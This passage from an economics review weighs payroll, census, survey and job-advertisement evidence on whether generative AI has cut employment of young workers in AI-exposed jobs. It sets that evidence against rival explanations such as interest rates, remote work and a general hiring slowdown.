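The same researchers' lab, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, now updates the series every month in its *Canaries dashboard*. By the October 2026 update, young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations had fallen further, with fainter signs of the same pattern up to age 34. Employment had fallen sharply among young software developers and customer-service workers. Among home health aides, whose work AI barely affects, employment had grown most in the youngest group.

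The dashboard also shows that in the most exposed fifth of occupations, young women's employment has shrunk by 4.5% a year since ChatGPT's release, compared with 2.5% for young men. But over the past year young women's employment also shrank by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth, while young men's grew by 1.1%. The gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths that year was under two percentage points for women and over four for men. Something besides AI exposure seems to be holding back young women's employment at these firms.

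### Government employment records

Firms choose whether to use ADP, and those in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed jobs. Government records don't depend on that choice. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses tables that match workers to their employers and give employment, hires, separations and earnings by age, industry and state. The tables don't record occupations, so the paper compares industries within states, such as insurance in Ohio, by how exposed their work is. This measure is imprecise, because an insurer's cleaners count as exposed and a programmer at a hospital may not.

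In the most exposed fifth of these cells, adjusted employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. In less exposed industries it was stable. Most of the fall came from a drop in hires, which began immediately and persisted. Young workers' earnings in the exposed industries also grew slightly more slowly. A few sectors dominate the most exposed fifth, but Tucker found that greater exposure was associated with fewer young hires in most parts of the economy.

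The hiring rate, however, had largely recovered by early 2025. For someone looking for a first job, the number of hires matters more, and it can stay low after the rate recovers. Suppose a group of firms employs 100 young workers and hires 20 each quarter, a rate of 20%. If the firms cut hiring to 16, the rate drops to 16%. Once departures reduce their young workforce to 80, 16 hires are again 20%, but the firms still hire four fewer young people each quarter than before.

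Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, extended the same government series to the end of 2025. In the 21 states with the longest records, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by about 13% in the most exposed fifth of industries and grew by about 9% in the others, compared with the year before ChatGPT's release. Dividing the first group's employment ratio by the second's, as in the payroll study, gives a gap of about 20%. That is close to ADP's 19%, and the government data don't depend on who buys payroll services. Employment of workers aged 35 to 44 in the exposed industries also lagged that of their peers elsewhere, by about 5%. Adjusting for that leaves a relative fall of about 16% for the young.

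They also found that the conclusion about hiring depends on how one counts a hire. If someone starts at a call centre in January and quits in February, a full count includes one hire and one separation, while a count of only the recruits still in the job at the end of the quarter leaves them out. Employment at the end of the quarter is the same either way. Separations made up about four-fifths of the young workers' relative loss in the full count, whereas the drop in hires made up about three-fifths in the end-of-quarter count.

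The narrower count seems closer to what matters for beginners, since a six-week job does little to start a career. Tucker's finding and the ADP result are both consistent with that count. Still, the finding of fewer hires rather than more departures is less settled than the payroll study alone suggests.

### Asking households

The Current Population Survey is the US government's monthly household survey. It covers the whole workforce, including people at tiny firms, and records what people were doing before they found work. But it follows only around 100,000 people, and when researchers divide them by age and AI exposure, some groups are so small that their numbers fluctuate.

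In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (Dallas Fed, January 2026), Atkinson and Yamco divided jobs into three groups by AI exposure and averaged the data over twelve months. The share of 20-to-24-year-olds in the most exposed third fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025, while employment in the other groups held steady or rose. This age group is about 9% of the labour force, so even if everyone in that 0.9-point drop had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

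Atkinson and Yamco then looked at how people move in and out of work. Young workers in exposed jobs were not becoming unemployed more often, and young unemployed people who had last worked in exposed jobs were finding work at about the same rate as others. But the rate at which young people entering the labour force went straight into the most exposed jobs had fallen by more than three percentage points since November 2023.

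Unemployment figures by occupation miss new graduates who can't find a first job in their field, because the underlying survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A computer science graduate who has never worked as a programmer and whose last job was in a café counts as an unemployed café worker. The unemployment rate among programmers can therefore stay flat even if new graduates are struggling to find programming jobs.

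In March 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, published an analysis with broadly similar results. Their measure, "observed exposure", counts a task only if AI could do it and people already use Claude for it at work, and it weights automating use twice as heavily as complementary use. Digital Watch's *AI exposure highlights jobs most at risk* lists programmers, customer-service representatives and financial analysts among the most exposed occupations on this measure. According to the Dutch news site IO+, Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but a "suggestive" slowdown in the hiring of 22-to-25-year-olds. Anthropic sells generative AI, so it has a stake in the findings, though it is not obvious which findings would suit it.

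Meng and Chen have the latest household figures, which run to September 2026. They found almost no gap between workers aged 22 to 25 and those aged 30 to 49 from November 2022 to June 2025, but a gap of about 12% from July 2025 to September 2026. Young people's employment in exposed occupations was flat, however, while their employment in other occupations had grown by about 8% and older workers' employment in exposed occupations by about 9%.

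The gap may start late because the effect on the whole economy only became noticeable in 2025, or because the survey sample was too small to show it earlier. Meng and Chen calculate that the survey could reliably detect only a gap of about 11% or more in the earlier period. The later gap also depends on how the data are weighted. When Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation, state and month the same weight, so that large groups no longer dominated, it shrank to 2% and was indistinguishable from zero. The gap in the government records remained after the same change.

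### France and Norway

Most of this evidence is American, and American hiring has been weak for young people generally. Palladino and colleagues (2026) studied permanent contracts in France. According to Meng and Chen's summary, firms hired fewer young workers into highly exposed jobs and also ended fewer of their contracts. This resembles the ADP pattern of lower turnover and harder entry.

In France, PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) found no clear relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and growth in its job advertisements. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, a review for the French Treasury by Chopard, Cotet and colleagues (2026), finds signs of a slowdown in young people's employment but no clear effect on employment as a whole. It also cites an OECD finding that vacancies in exposed industries had not moved very differently from vacancies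 elsewhere, except in the United States.

Norway is the clearest contrary case. Roberto Iacono and Dennis Facius avoided sampling problems by using the country's complete records of employers and employees from 2015 to March 2025. They compared 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed and other occupations before and after ChatGPT's release and found "no solid evidence" that AI had displaced them, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers*. The Norwegian data stop before the months in which Meng and Chen see a gap in the American household survey. But the ADP gap was already 15% by July 2025, so timing alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the countries.

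### Job advertisements

Firms can change their job advertisements well before their payrolls change, so advertisements should give an early sign of AI's effects on employment. In Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), New York Fed economists Richard Audoly, Miles Guerin and Giorgio Topa used American advertisements from 2018 to 2025, collected by the data company Lightcast. They sorted occupations by Anthropic's measure of observed exposure to AI and counted scores of at least 0.2 as high. Advertisements for highly exposed occupations fell relative to others, but the fall began before ChatGPT's release and levelled off after 2023.

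They then compared junior and senior advertisements within the highly exposed occupations, using Lightcast's labels. If employers were cutting back on beginners in particular, junior advertisements should have fallen further than senior ones. The difference between the two rose and fell with no trend. This is hard to reconcile with the payroll study, in which young workers lost ground to older colleagues in the same occupations.

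Part of the answer may be that one advertisement can lead to many hires or few, so a firm can cut its graduate intake without advertising any less. Employers' descriptions of junior work are also changing. Wang and colleagues found that from late 2023 about 71% of the fall in AI exposure among senior advertisements came from a change in which jobs employers advertised. For junior advertisements, changes in the listed tasks mattered more. They also found that senior advertisements were on average more exposed than junior ones, which does not fit well with the idea that AI mainly threatens simple junior work.

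The newest figures by experience level do show a decline. Irwin and Brown (2026) report the main results of *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, which the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, published with RAISE US in November 2026. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, the share was virtually unchanged.

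That is a modest fall. If 40% of an industry's advertisements were normally for entry-level jobs, a drop of 3% to 8% would lower the share to about 39% to 37%. The share would also fall if the number of entry-level advertisements held steady while senior ones increased. The New York Fed comparison stays within occupations, whereas the Burning Glass figures cover whole industries. A bank that advertises for fewer clerks and more engineers would lower its entry-level share without changing the mix in either occupation. The Burning Glass data also run further into 2026.

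The same report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute this to reduced hiring, not layoffs, and caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may be partly responsible.

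The openings rate, the share of all jobs that are vacant, rose from 4% in December 2025 to 4.6% in October 2026, its highest since May 2024. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that finance and professional services, two of the most exposed fields, led October's openings. The hiring rate held steady. So employers are looking for more people in exposed fields but have not yet hired more, and the official figures don't separate entry-level openings from the rest.

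### Comparing the estimates

| Source | What it counts | For whom | Until | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Full-time jobs at ADP clients, by occupation | Ages 22–25 | June 2026 | 19% below less exposed peers; fewer hires |
| Tucker | Jobs and hires in US government records, by industry and state | Ages 22–24 | Mid-2025 | 12% fall in the most exposed fifth; fewer hires |
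| Meng and Chen, records | Jobs in the same records | Ages 22–24, against 35–44 | End of 2025 | Relative fall of about 16% |
| Meng and Chen, survey | People in work, US household survey | Ages 22–25, against 30–49 | September 2026 | Relative fall of about 12% since July 2025, almost none before |
| Atkinson and Yamco | People in work, US household survey | Ages 20–24 | September 2025 | Share in the most exposed jobs down from 16.4% to 15.5% |
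| Massenkoff and McCrory, in IO+ | Unemployment and hiring | Exposed workers; hiring at ages 22–25 | Published March 2026 | No systematic rise in unemployment; "suggestive" hiring slowdown |
| Palladino and colleagues, in Meng and Chen | Permanent contracts, France | Young workers | Published 2026 | Fewer hires and fewer terminations in exposed jobs |
| Iacono and Facius, in AlphaGalileo | All employee records, Norway | Ages 22–25 | March 2025 | No solid evidence of displacement |
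| Liberty Street Economics | Online job advertisements, US | Junior and senior posts | 2025 | Relative fall began before ChatGPT; no junior–senior split |
| Burning Glass Institute, in Irwin and Brown | Entry-level share of advertisements, US | Industries with wide AI use | June 2026 | 3% to 8% below the 2021–2026 average |

Employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs has lagged in all the American sources, but it has not fallen in all of them. It fell by 11% in ADP's records and by 13% in the government's, but was flat in the household survey. Some of the difference comes from whether workers are sorted by industry or by occupation, and some from the survey's small samples.

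To test how far their result applies to the rest of the country, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared ADP's data with the American Community Survey, a much larger household survey that the Census Bureau runs every year. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in ADP's data but by only 2 in the survey. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey for 2024, and without weights the survey's gap is about 5 points.

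The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in ADP's data and 21 in the survey. They disagree even on the direction of the gap in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers were 7 points behind in ADP's data but 25 points ahead in the survey.

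## Other explanations for the fall in young workers' hiring

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates faster than it had in forty years, technology firms were ending a hiring boom, and many office workers were doing part of their jobs from home. Each of these changes could have made employers less willing to hire beginners, and each may have had its largest effect in the office occupations rated as highly exposed to AI.

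### A general slowdown in hiring

If employers cut all hiring by the same proportion, their young workforce shrinks most, because young workers join and leave firms more often. Suppose a firm has 100 young workers and 100 older ones. In a normal year, 50 young workers and 15 older ones leave, and the firm hires the same number of each. If it then hires 20% fewer people of every age and departures stay the same, it takes on 40 young workers and 12 older ones. It ends the year with 90 young workers and 97 older ones, even though it did not single out young workers.

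American employers have behaved roughly like this since 2023. In the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), William Rodgers and Alice Kassens describe a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, in which job openings and hiring have fallen since April 2023 while layoffs have stayed low. The share of people in work has dropped substantially among 18-to-24-year-olds and by 3.2 percentage points among new graduates entering the labour force, but has hardly changed among people aged 25 to 64.

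The hiring slowdown is large by past standards. American employers hired about 3.3% of their workforce a month in the year to March 2026, down from 4.4% in the year to March 2022 and about the same as in 2013, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026). The institute, a think tank, also found that hiring had fallen less in the industries where young graduates tend to work than in the economy as a whole. It concludes that young graduates are struggling because of a lack of hiring, not because of AI.

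That conclusion goes further than the data allow. The hiring figures cover whole industries and don't record age or occupation, so if a bank stopped recruiting junior analysts and hired experienced ones instead, its hiring would look unchanged. A general slowdown also explains only why young workers do worse than older ones. The payroll study found a gap between young workers in exposed occupations and those in other jobs, and an equal cut in hiring across occupations would not cause that gap unless exposed occupations depended more on new recruits.

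A general hiring slowdown probably shrinks the 22-to-25 age group more in occupations that people usually enter at 22 than in those they can enter at 18. A roofer can start at 18, so 21-year-old roofers who turn 22 partly replace those who age out of the group. A junior analyst usually starts at 22, so the group of analysts aged 22 to 25 depends almost entirely on hiring. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year. The 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter because nobody replaces the 22-year-olds who turn 23, while the older groups stay the same size because they gain as many workers from the group below as they lose to age.

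Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether late entry into graduate jobs explained the gap. If it did, the gap should disappear in occupations that don't require a degree, but they found a similar gap there. They also found one among 18-to-21-year-olds, although that group is small and its numbers fluctuate. So the slowdown explains much of young people's trouble finding work, but it doesn't easily explain the extra trouble in exposed occupations.

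### Earlier recessions

Meng and Chen asked whether downturns before generative AI had produced the same gap. They measured what happened during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, using the government employment records that showed the relative fall of about 16%. They kept the same industry ranking, 21 states and age groups (22 to 24 and 35 to 44).

Their measure is a triple difference. It takes the change in young workers' employment in exposed industries and subtracts the change in their employment elsewhere. It then subtracts the same difference for older workers, which removes anything that affected both age groups in exposed industries. The changes are in logarithms, which are close to percentages when small, and a value of -0.178 means a fall of about 16%.

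| Change in log employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2021–22 to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | -0.108 | -0.259 | -0.143 |
| Young, other industries | 0.062 | -0.090 | 0.082 |
| Older, exposed industries | -0.068 | -0.077 | 0.023 |
| Older, other industries | -0.065 | -0.101 | 0.069 |
| Triple difference | -0.168 | -0.193 | -0.178 |

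The bottom row weakens the case that the recent gap is a sign of AI. In 2001, before employers could replace clerks with chatbots, young workers in the same industries fell behind by about as much. Banks, insurers and consultancies seem to hire fewer young people when business is bad, whatever the technology.

The rows above it look less alike. In both earlier episodes, exposed industries also shed workers aged 35 to 44, whereas this time the figure for that group is slightly positive, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. There has also been no recession since 2022, yet the recent loss for young workers is as large as in one. Meng and Chen calculated the same measure for 30 overlapping three-year periods between 2004 and 2019, excluding the 2007–09 recession. It nearly always fell between -0.084 and 0.083, so -0.178 is well outside the usual range.

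Meng and Chen devised the historical comparison after seeing their main results, and they did not formally test whether the three episodes are equal. They also reassigned the exposure labels at random. When any industry could receive any label, a gap as large as the real one appeared in only about 0.2% of tries. When they shuffled labels only within broad sectors, for example between two kinds of financial firm, it appeared in about 12%. The evidence is therefore stronger that young workers lost ground in certain sectors than that, within a sector, they lost more where AI exposure was higher.

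### Interest rates and the timing of the fall

Higher interest rates discourage firms from spending now for a return later, as they do when they hire a beginner who needs two years of training. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, counted American job advertisements in Lightcast's data and found that advertisements for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release.

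They also doubt that firms could have reacted to ChatGPT so fast. In the 2025 version of the payroll study, almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI only began selling other companies access to ChatGPT's model for their own software in March 2023, and it released a business version, with promises about data security, that August. In late 2023, fewer than one in ten large firms told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI within six months. That survey still asked only about AI used to produce goods and services, so it missed some use, but hardly enough to support the idea that AI had reorganised offices across the country by mid-2023. Google sells AI and has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but that doesn't change the dates.

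In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) conceded part of the point about timing. Once they control for shocks to each firm, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they write that earlier declines were probably partly due to causes other than AI. They made no such concession about interest rates. They used estimates by the economist Gregor Zens and colleagues of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates, and found that AI-exposed occupations were on average less sensitive. Construction workers, for example, are affected quickly by a rise in rates but have little exposure to AI.

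The August 2026 version of the payroll study uses the same data in its regressions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, first without controls and then with a control for interest-rate sensitivity, which in effect compares occupations that are similarly sensitive to interest rates. Growth in the most exposed fifth was 17.9 percentage points lower without controls and 17.8 points lower with the control.

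The control is only as good as its estimates of each industry's sensitivity to interest rates. These come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected software firms and consultancies. They also don't distinguish young workers from old. Meng and Chen instead measured sensitivity by how each industry's employment had responded to unexpected changes in monetary policy since 2000. Their measure failed a basic check, because the industries it marked as most sensitive did only a little worse than others after the rate rises. They conclude that they cannot rule out interest rates as an explanation.

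Tucker's Census Bureau paper, *You're (not) Hired*, gives the most useful estimate of how much monetary policy could have contributed. Tucker found that industries highly exposed to AI were not especially sensitive to surprises in monetary policy. Tucker estimated that such surprises up to 2023 could explain at most a quarter of young workers' relative decline by mid-2025, or up to three percentage points of a 12% fall. Tucker found no evidence that they could explain the rapid drop in hires.

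The Stanford researchers also note that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. The strength of this evidence depends on how fast young workers turn over. In the earlier example, half of the young workers leave each year. If the firm cuts its intake from 50 to 40 and keeps it there, the number of young workers falls from 100 to 90, then 85, 82.5 and about 81, and eventually settles at 80. Three quarters of that fall comes in the first two years, so most of the effect of a cut made in 2022 should have been over by 2025. Yet the payroll gap grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026. If young workers instead stayed until they turned 26, the same 20% cut would take four years to work through, with the number falling by five each year. That would fit the data better, but the fall would also be nearly finished by now. If the gap went on widening through 2027,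 it would be very hard to explain by the interest rates of 2022.

The fall may also reflect technology firms cutting back after their pandemic hiring, and a 2022 tax change that stopped firms from deducting software development costs immediately. Both should matter mostly for technology jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate for young workers hardly changed when they left out computer occupations, and it shrank only slightly when they left out technology firms.

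### A problem specific to graduates

Controlling for education weakens the payroll result more than any other control. When the Stanford researchers compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the shortfall for the most exposed fifth fell from 17.9 points to 9.1 and was only weakly significant. Among firms they could follow from 2021 instead of 2018, the same comparison reduced the shortfall from 19.3 points to 5.9, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

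Graduates may be struggling to find work for reasons unrelated to AI. Students who learned from home for part of their degree or their last years of school may be less prepared, and employers may have noticed. Because graduates work mostly in occupations exposed to AI, a fall in their hiring for this reason would look like an effect of that exposure.

But controlling for the share of graduates may also remove part of AI's own effect. If AI reduces hiring wherever a job rests on what people learn at university, then accounting and financial analysis, where most workers are graduates, would both lose young recruits. Comparing only occupations with the same share of graduates removes any losses that graduate occupations had in common, including those caused by AI. Economists call this a bad control, because it holds fixed something through which the cause may work. Like-for-like comparisons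 are also scarce here, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

Splitting the occupations by education helps a little to separate the explanations. Where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young workers' employment fell overall, and the size of the fall varied little with exposure to AI. This is more consistent with a problem common to graduates, or with an effect of AI that the exposure scores are too crude to rank. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment grew in the least exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed, and this gap extended to workers up to the age of 30. A shortage of well-prepared graduates can't explain the decline in exposed occupations such as bank teller and office clerk.

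The researchers treat 18 and 9 points as the ends of a range, but other causes could reduce the lower figure further.

### Trends before ChatGPT

Young workers in exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home while restaurants and shops closed. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. This relative employment has fallen by about 30 points since that peak.

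So part of the decline is a return to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that this part was over by November 2022, when the relative position of exposed occupations was back at about its pre-pandemic level. The remaining 17-point decline took it well below that level. If the end of a boom were the only cause, they argue, the decline should have stopped in November 2022.

The argument is fair, but their figures also complicate it. Exposed occupations lost 13 points in the roughly two and a half years before ChatGPT's release and 17 in the three and a half years after it, or about five points a year in both periods. These totals alone don't show when the release happened. The fall could be one continuous decline with a single cause, or a correction that happened to end as the effect of AI began, though the second explanation requires a coincidence.

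Tucker's records show a sharper break. *You're (not) Hired* reports that, compared with older workers in the same industries, new jobs for young workers and hires to replace leavers both dropped abruptly when ChatGPT came out. The records also contain some evidence of earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic, which Tucker thinks may reflect remote work and the rising education of workers in exposed occupations. An abrupt drop at the release also fits the AI explanation less well than it seems to, because few firms could have put the software to serious use that winter.

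The household survey provides weaker evidence on this point. Meng and Chen calculated that its recent gap of 0.127 would no longer be distinguishable from zero if unrelated drift after the release were even 7% as large as the biggest year-to-year drift before it.

### Remote work

Remote work gives firms more reason to hire experienced people instead of beginners. A manager who sits beside a new analyst can spot and correct a mistake in a minute. When both work from home, the same correction takes a message or a call, and often doesn't happen. Beginners therefore cost more to supervise and take longer to become useful. Studies of office work support this mechanism. The economists Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback on their work, with the largest benefits for the young and newly hired.

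Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that researchers have mistaken the effect of remote work for the effect of AI. The occupations that can use AI are largely those that people can do from home. Across 683 occupations, the rankings by exposure to AI and by exposure to remote work have a correlation of 0.77. A study that looks only at AI exposure will therefore also pick up much of the effect of remote work.

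Lambert and Schindler tested this with data on 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job advertisements. The data covered the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They measured the share of hires going into junior posts and the share of advertisements asking for no more than three years' experience. When tested separately, AI exposure and remote-work exposure predicted almost identical falls. When they included both at once, the effect of remote work stayed about the same, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

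A comparison like this relies on occupations where the two scores differ. Receptionists, for example, are quite exposed to AI but can't work from home, while lawyers score high for remote work and lower for AI. Junior hiring fell more in occupations like law. Lambert and Schindler estimate that by 2025 about one in 20 hires of financial analysts had switched from junior to senior, relative to hires of carpenters, who rarely work from home.

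Lambert and Schindler also found that, among firms with a similar mix of occupations, those that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors. This is stronger evidence than an exposure score, although firms that chose to offer remote work may have differed in other ways. They had no comparable record of which firms used AI, so the comparison was somewhat uneven. It set remote work that employers actually offered against a language model's estimate of which tasks AI could speed up. Their simulations showed that random errors in the AI score would have to be implausibly large to produce their result. This doesn't rule out systematic errors, which could arise, for example, because the score reflects what a 2023 model could do.

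Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried the same control on the payroll data, using Lambert and Schindler's own figures for remote work. The shortfall for the most exposed fifth fell from 17.9 points to 15.2. With an older measure of which jobs people can do from home, it was 17.3. They also looked only at occupations that people can't do from home, such as bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks, where remote work can't have made supervision harder. Young workers in these occupations still fared worse where AI exposure was higher.

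Finally, the Stanford researchers copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The two teams therefore disagree mainly because their data differ. LinkedIn profiles cover only people who keep one. The teams also define juniors differently, with Lambert and Schindler using job title and work history and the Stanford researchers using age. A 35-year-old who moves into a trainee post counts as junior only in Lambert and Schindler's study.

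In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais attribute 64% of the recent rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work. That figure covers unemployed graduates looking for work in any field, while the payroll study counts young people in exposed jobs, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

The economist David Deming proposes in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (2026), an essay for the newsletter Forked Lightning, that remote work and AI may also have acted one after the other. The share of hires going to juniors had already fallen by about five points from its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out, which AI can't explain. But when people began working from home, work done in conversation moved into shared documents, support tickets and message threads, which software can read.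 Deming cites Gregor Schubert's finding that firms that took up remote work in the pandemic were more likely to invest in AI later.

If that is right, controlling for remote work also removes some of the effect of AI, as controlling for education does. Lambert and Schindler's data also end in 2025. Deming suggests that it makes more sense to look for effects of AI from the release of the coding agent Claude Code in May 2025 than from the release of ChatGPT, and most of their evidence comes from before that date. Lambert and Schindler say that their evidence doesn't rule out a strong effect of AI on employment.

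### Payroll records against national surveys

Some of the gap may arise because ADP's sample includes few firms with under ten employees. If young analysts who would once have joined a large bank now join small new firms, ADP's data would show the drop in hiring at the bank but not the new jobs. This is possible, since applications to start businesses have run well above their pre-pandemic level. But research that the Stanford team cites suggests that start-ups built around AI employ fewer, more senior people.

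When Brynjolfsson and colleagues restricted the American Community Survey to full-time employees, its small gap of about 2 points barely changed, so ADP's coverage of only full-time staff does not explain the difference between the two sources.

Meng and Chen calculated the payroll study's headline statistic from the monthly household survey, using the same division of occupations. They found a gap of about 13%, with a margin of error from 4% to 23%, compared with 19% in the ADP data. The two results are compatible, but mostly because the survey is so imprecise.

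Their main household comparison depends heavily on how one averages. The triple difference is -0.127 for the country as a whole but -0.020 when every combination of occupation, state and month counts equally. For example, if one occupation with 910 young workers loses a fifth of them and nine occupations with 10 each lose nobody, total employment falls by 18%, from 1,000 to 818, but the average fall across the ten occupations is 2%. The total is the right figure for how many young people hold exposed jobs, but the small average suggests that the loss may be confined to a few large occupations, or that a handful of noisy survey figures may be driving it. Equal weighting also has to drop any combination in which the survey found no young workers, so it can miss cases where the last one left.

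The result from the government records holds up under the same test. The national triple difference is -0.156 when Meng and Chen add up employment and -0.162 when they count each combination of industry, state and quarter equally. These records therefore give much firmer evidence of a relative fall in young workers' employment than the household survey does.

### Putting the controls together

The Stanford researchers also included interest rates, education and remote work in one regression. The table shows how much more slowly employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026.

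| Control | Firms followed from 2018 (points) | Firms followed from 2021 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Interest-rate sensitivity | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Remote work, from job advertisements | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

With all three controls, the estimated shortfall is 8 points, with a margin of error from a shortfall of about 19 points to a gain of 3. That range is consistent with no effect of AI and with one as large as the uncontrolled figure. Controlling for education accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two estimates, and the data don't show whether to control for it.

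Two further findings give mixed evidence on whether AI contributed to the fall. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states where they use it least. This is only suggestive, because states with many Claude users may also have more technology firms and more remote work. The payroll study's best clue to AI's role was that young workers lost ground where people use AI to automate tasks but not where they use it as a helper. Meng and Chen looked for the same pattern in the household survey. They found a difference in the same direction, but it was well within the margin of error, and a similar one already existed between 2018 and 2021.

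Interest rates and the slump in technology hiring are the weakest candidates for the main cause, though rates probably explain some of the early decline. The general hiring slowdown is real and is the simplest explanation for why young workers have fared worse than older ones, but it doesn't explain on its own why they have fared worse in occupations exposed to AI. Remote work and a problem specific to graduates may both be partial causes, but they overlap so closely with AI that occupation scores can't separate their effects. Comparing firms that use AI with similar firms that don't would work better, but ADP's data don't allow this because the firms are anonymous.

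## What happens to junior jobs in firms that adopt AI

Comparing firms that have adopted AI with similar firms that haven't is a better test of whether AI reduces junior hiring than comparing occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Insurers, for example, all have work that AI could do, but some have rebuilt their claims departments around AI tools while others have barely tried them. If AI is reducing junior hiring, the fall should be larger at the insurers that use it. A general slump or a badly prepared cohort of graduates should reduce junior hiring about equally in both groups.

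Economists usually make this comparison with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose junior employment falls from 100 to 90 at the adopting insurers and from 100 to 96 at the others. The method assumes that junior employment at the adopters would also have fallen by four without AI, so it attributes the other six to AI. Nobody can check that assumption, but researchers can check whether junior employment followed the same path in both groups before AI arrived.

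The method also measures only the difference between adopters and other firms. If all insurers stopped recruiting trainees in 2023 because managers expected AI to do the work soon, junior employment would fall at all of them and the estimate would be zero. If adopters took customers from their competitors, who then hired fewer trainees, AI would look better for junior jobs than it was. Economists call this the missing intercept problem.

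### Who adopts AI, and how researchers can tell

Workers and firms that adopt AI were often doing better already. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that Danish workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to. The entire gap existed before ChatGPT came out, so anyone looking only at 2024 pay would have wrongly attributed it to chatbots.

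The same problem arises with firms. In the sample used by *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), the firms that eventually adopted an AI coding assistant were already growing faster before its launch. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, found that among firms with exposed work, those with more technical and managerial capacity in 2022 were more likely to adopt generative AI later. In Denmark, employers' choice to encourage chatbots looks closer to chance. Within an occupation, the firm characteristics that Humlum and Vestergaard could observe, such as age, size and productivity, explained only 1.3% of the variation in which employers did so.

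Researchers also struggle to identify which firms have adopted AI, because no public register lists them. Job advertisements, staff surveys and an AI company's sales records each capture a different kind of adoption, which ranges from a manager's email allowing staff to use ChatGPT to engineers building AI into the firm's software.

### Slower junior hiring at American adopters

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses job advertisements to identify firms that have adopted generative AI. The figures here are from the May 2026 version, which covers 65 million workers at 281,000 American firms and takes its data on workers mostly from LinkedIn profiles. The researchers searched nearly 199 million advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model" and found about 603,000 that matched. A language model then read these and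 picked out 132,000 for "GenAI integrators", the researchers' term for people hired to build generative AI into a firm's work.

Any firm with at least one such advertisement counted as an adopter. By March 2025, 10,433 firms were adopters, making up 3.7% of the firms but 16% of the jobs. They averaged about 546 employees, compared with 108 at the other firms. Juniors were people in the lowest two of seven seniority levels, which the data company Revelio Labs assigns from job titles, work histories and age.

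From 2015 to the end of 2022, junior employment followed similar trends at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. It then fell at the adopters, and within six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. The junior job losses were concentrated in occupations with high AI exposure. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters than at other firms, as it had for years.

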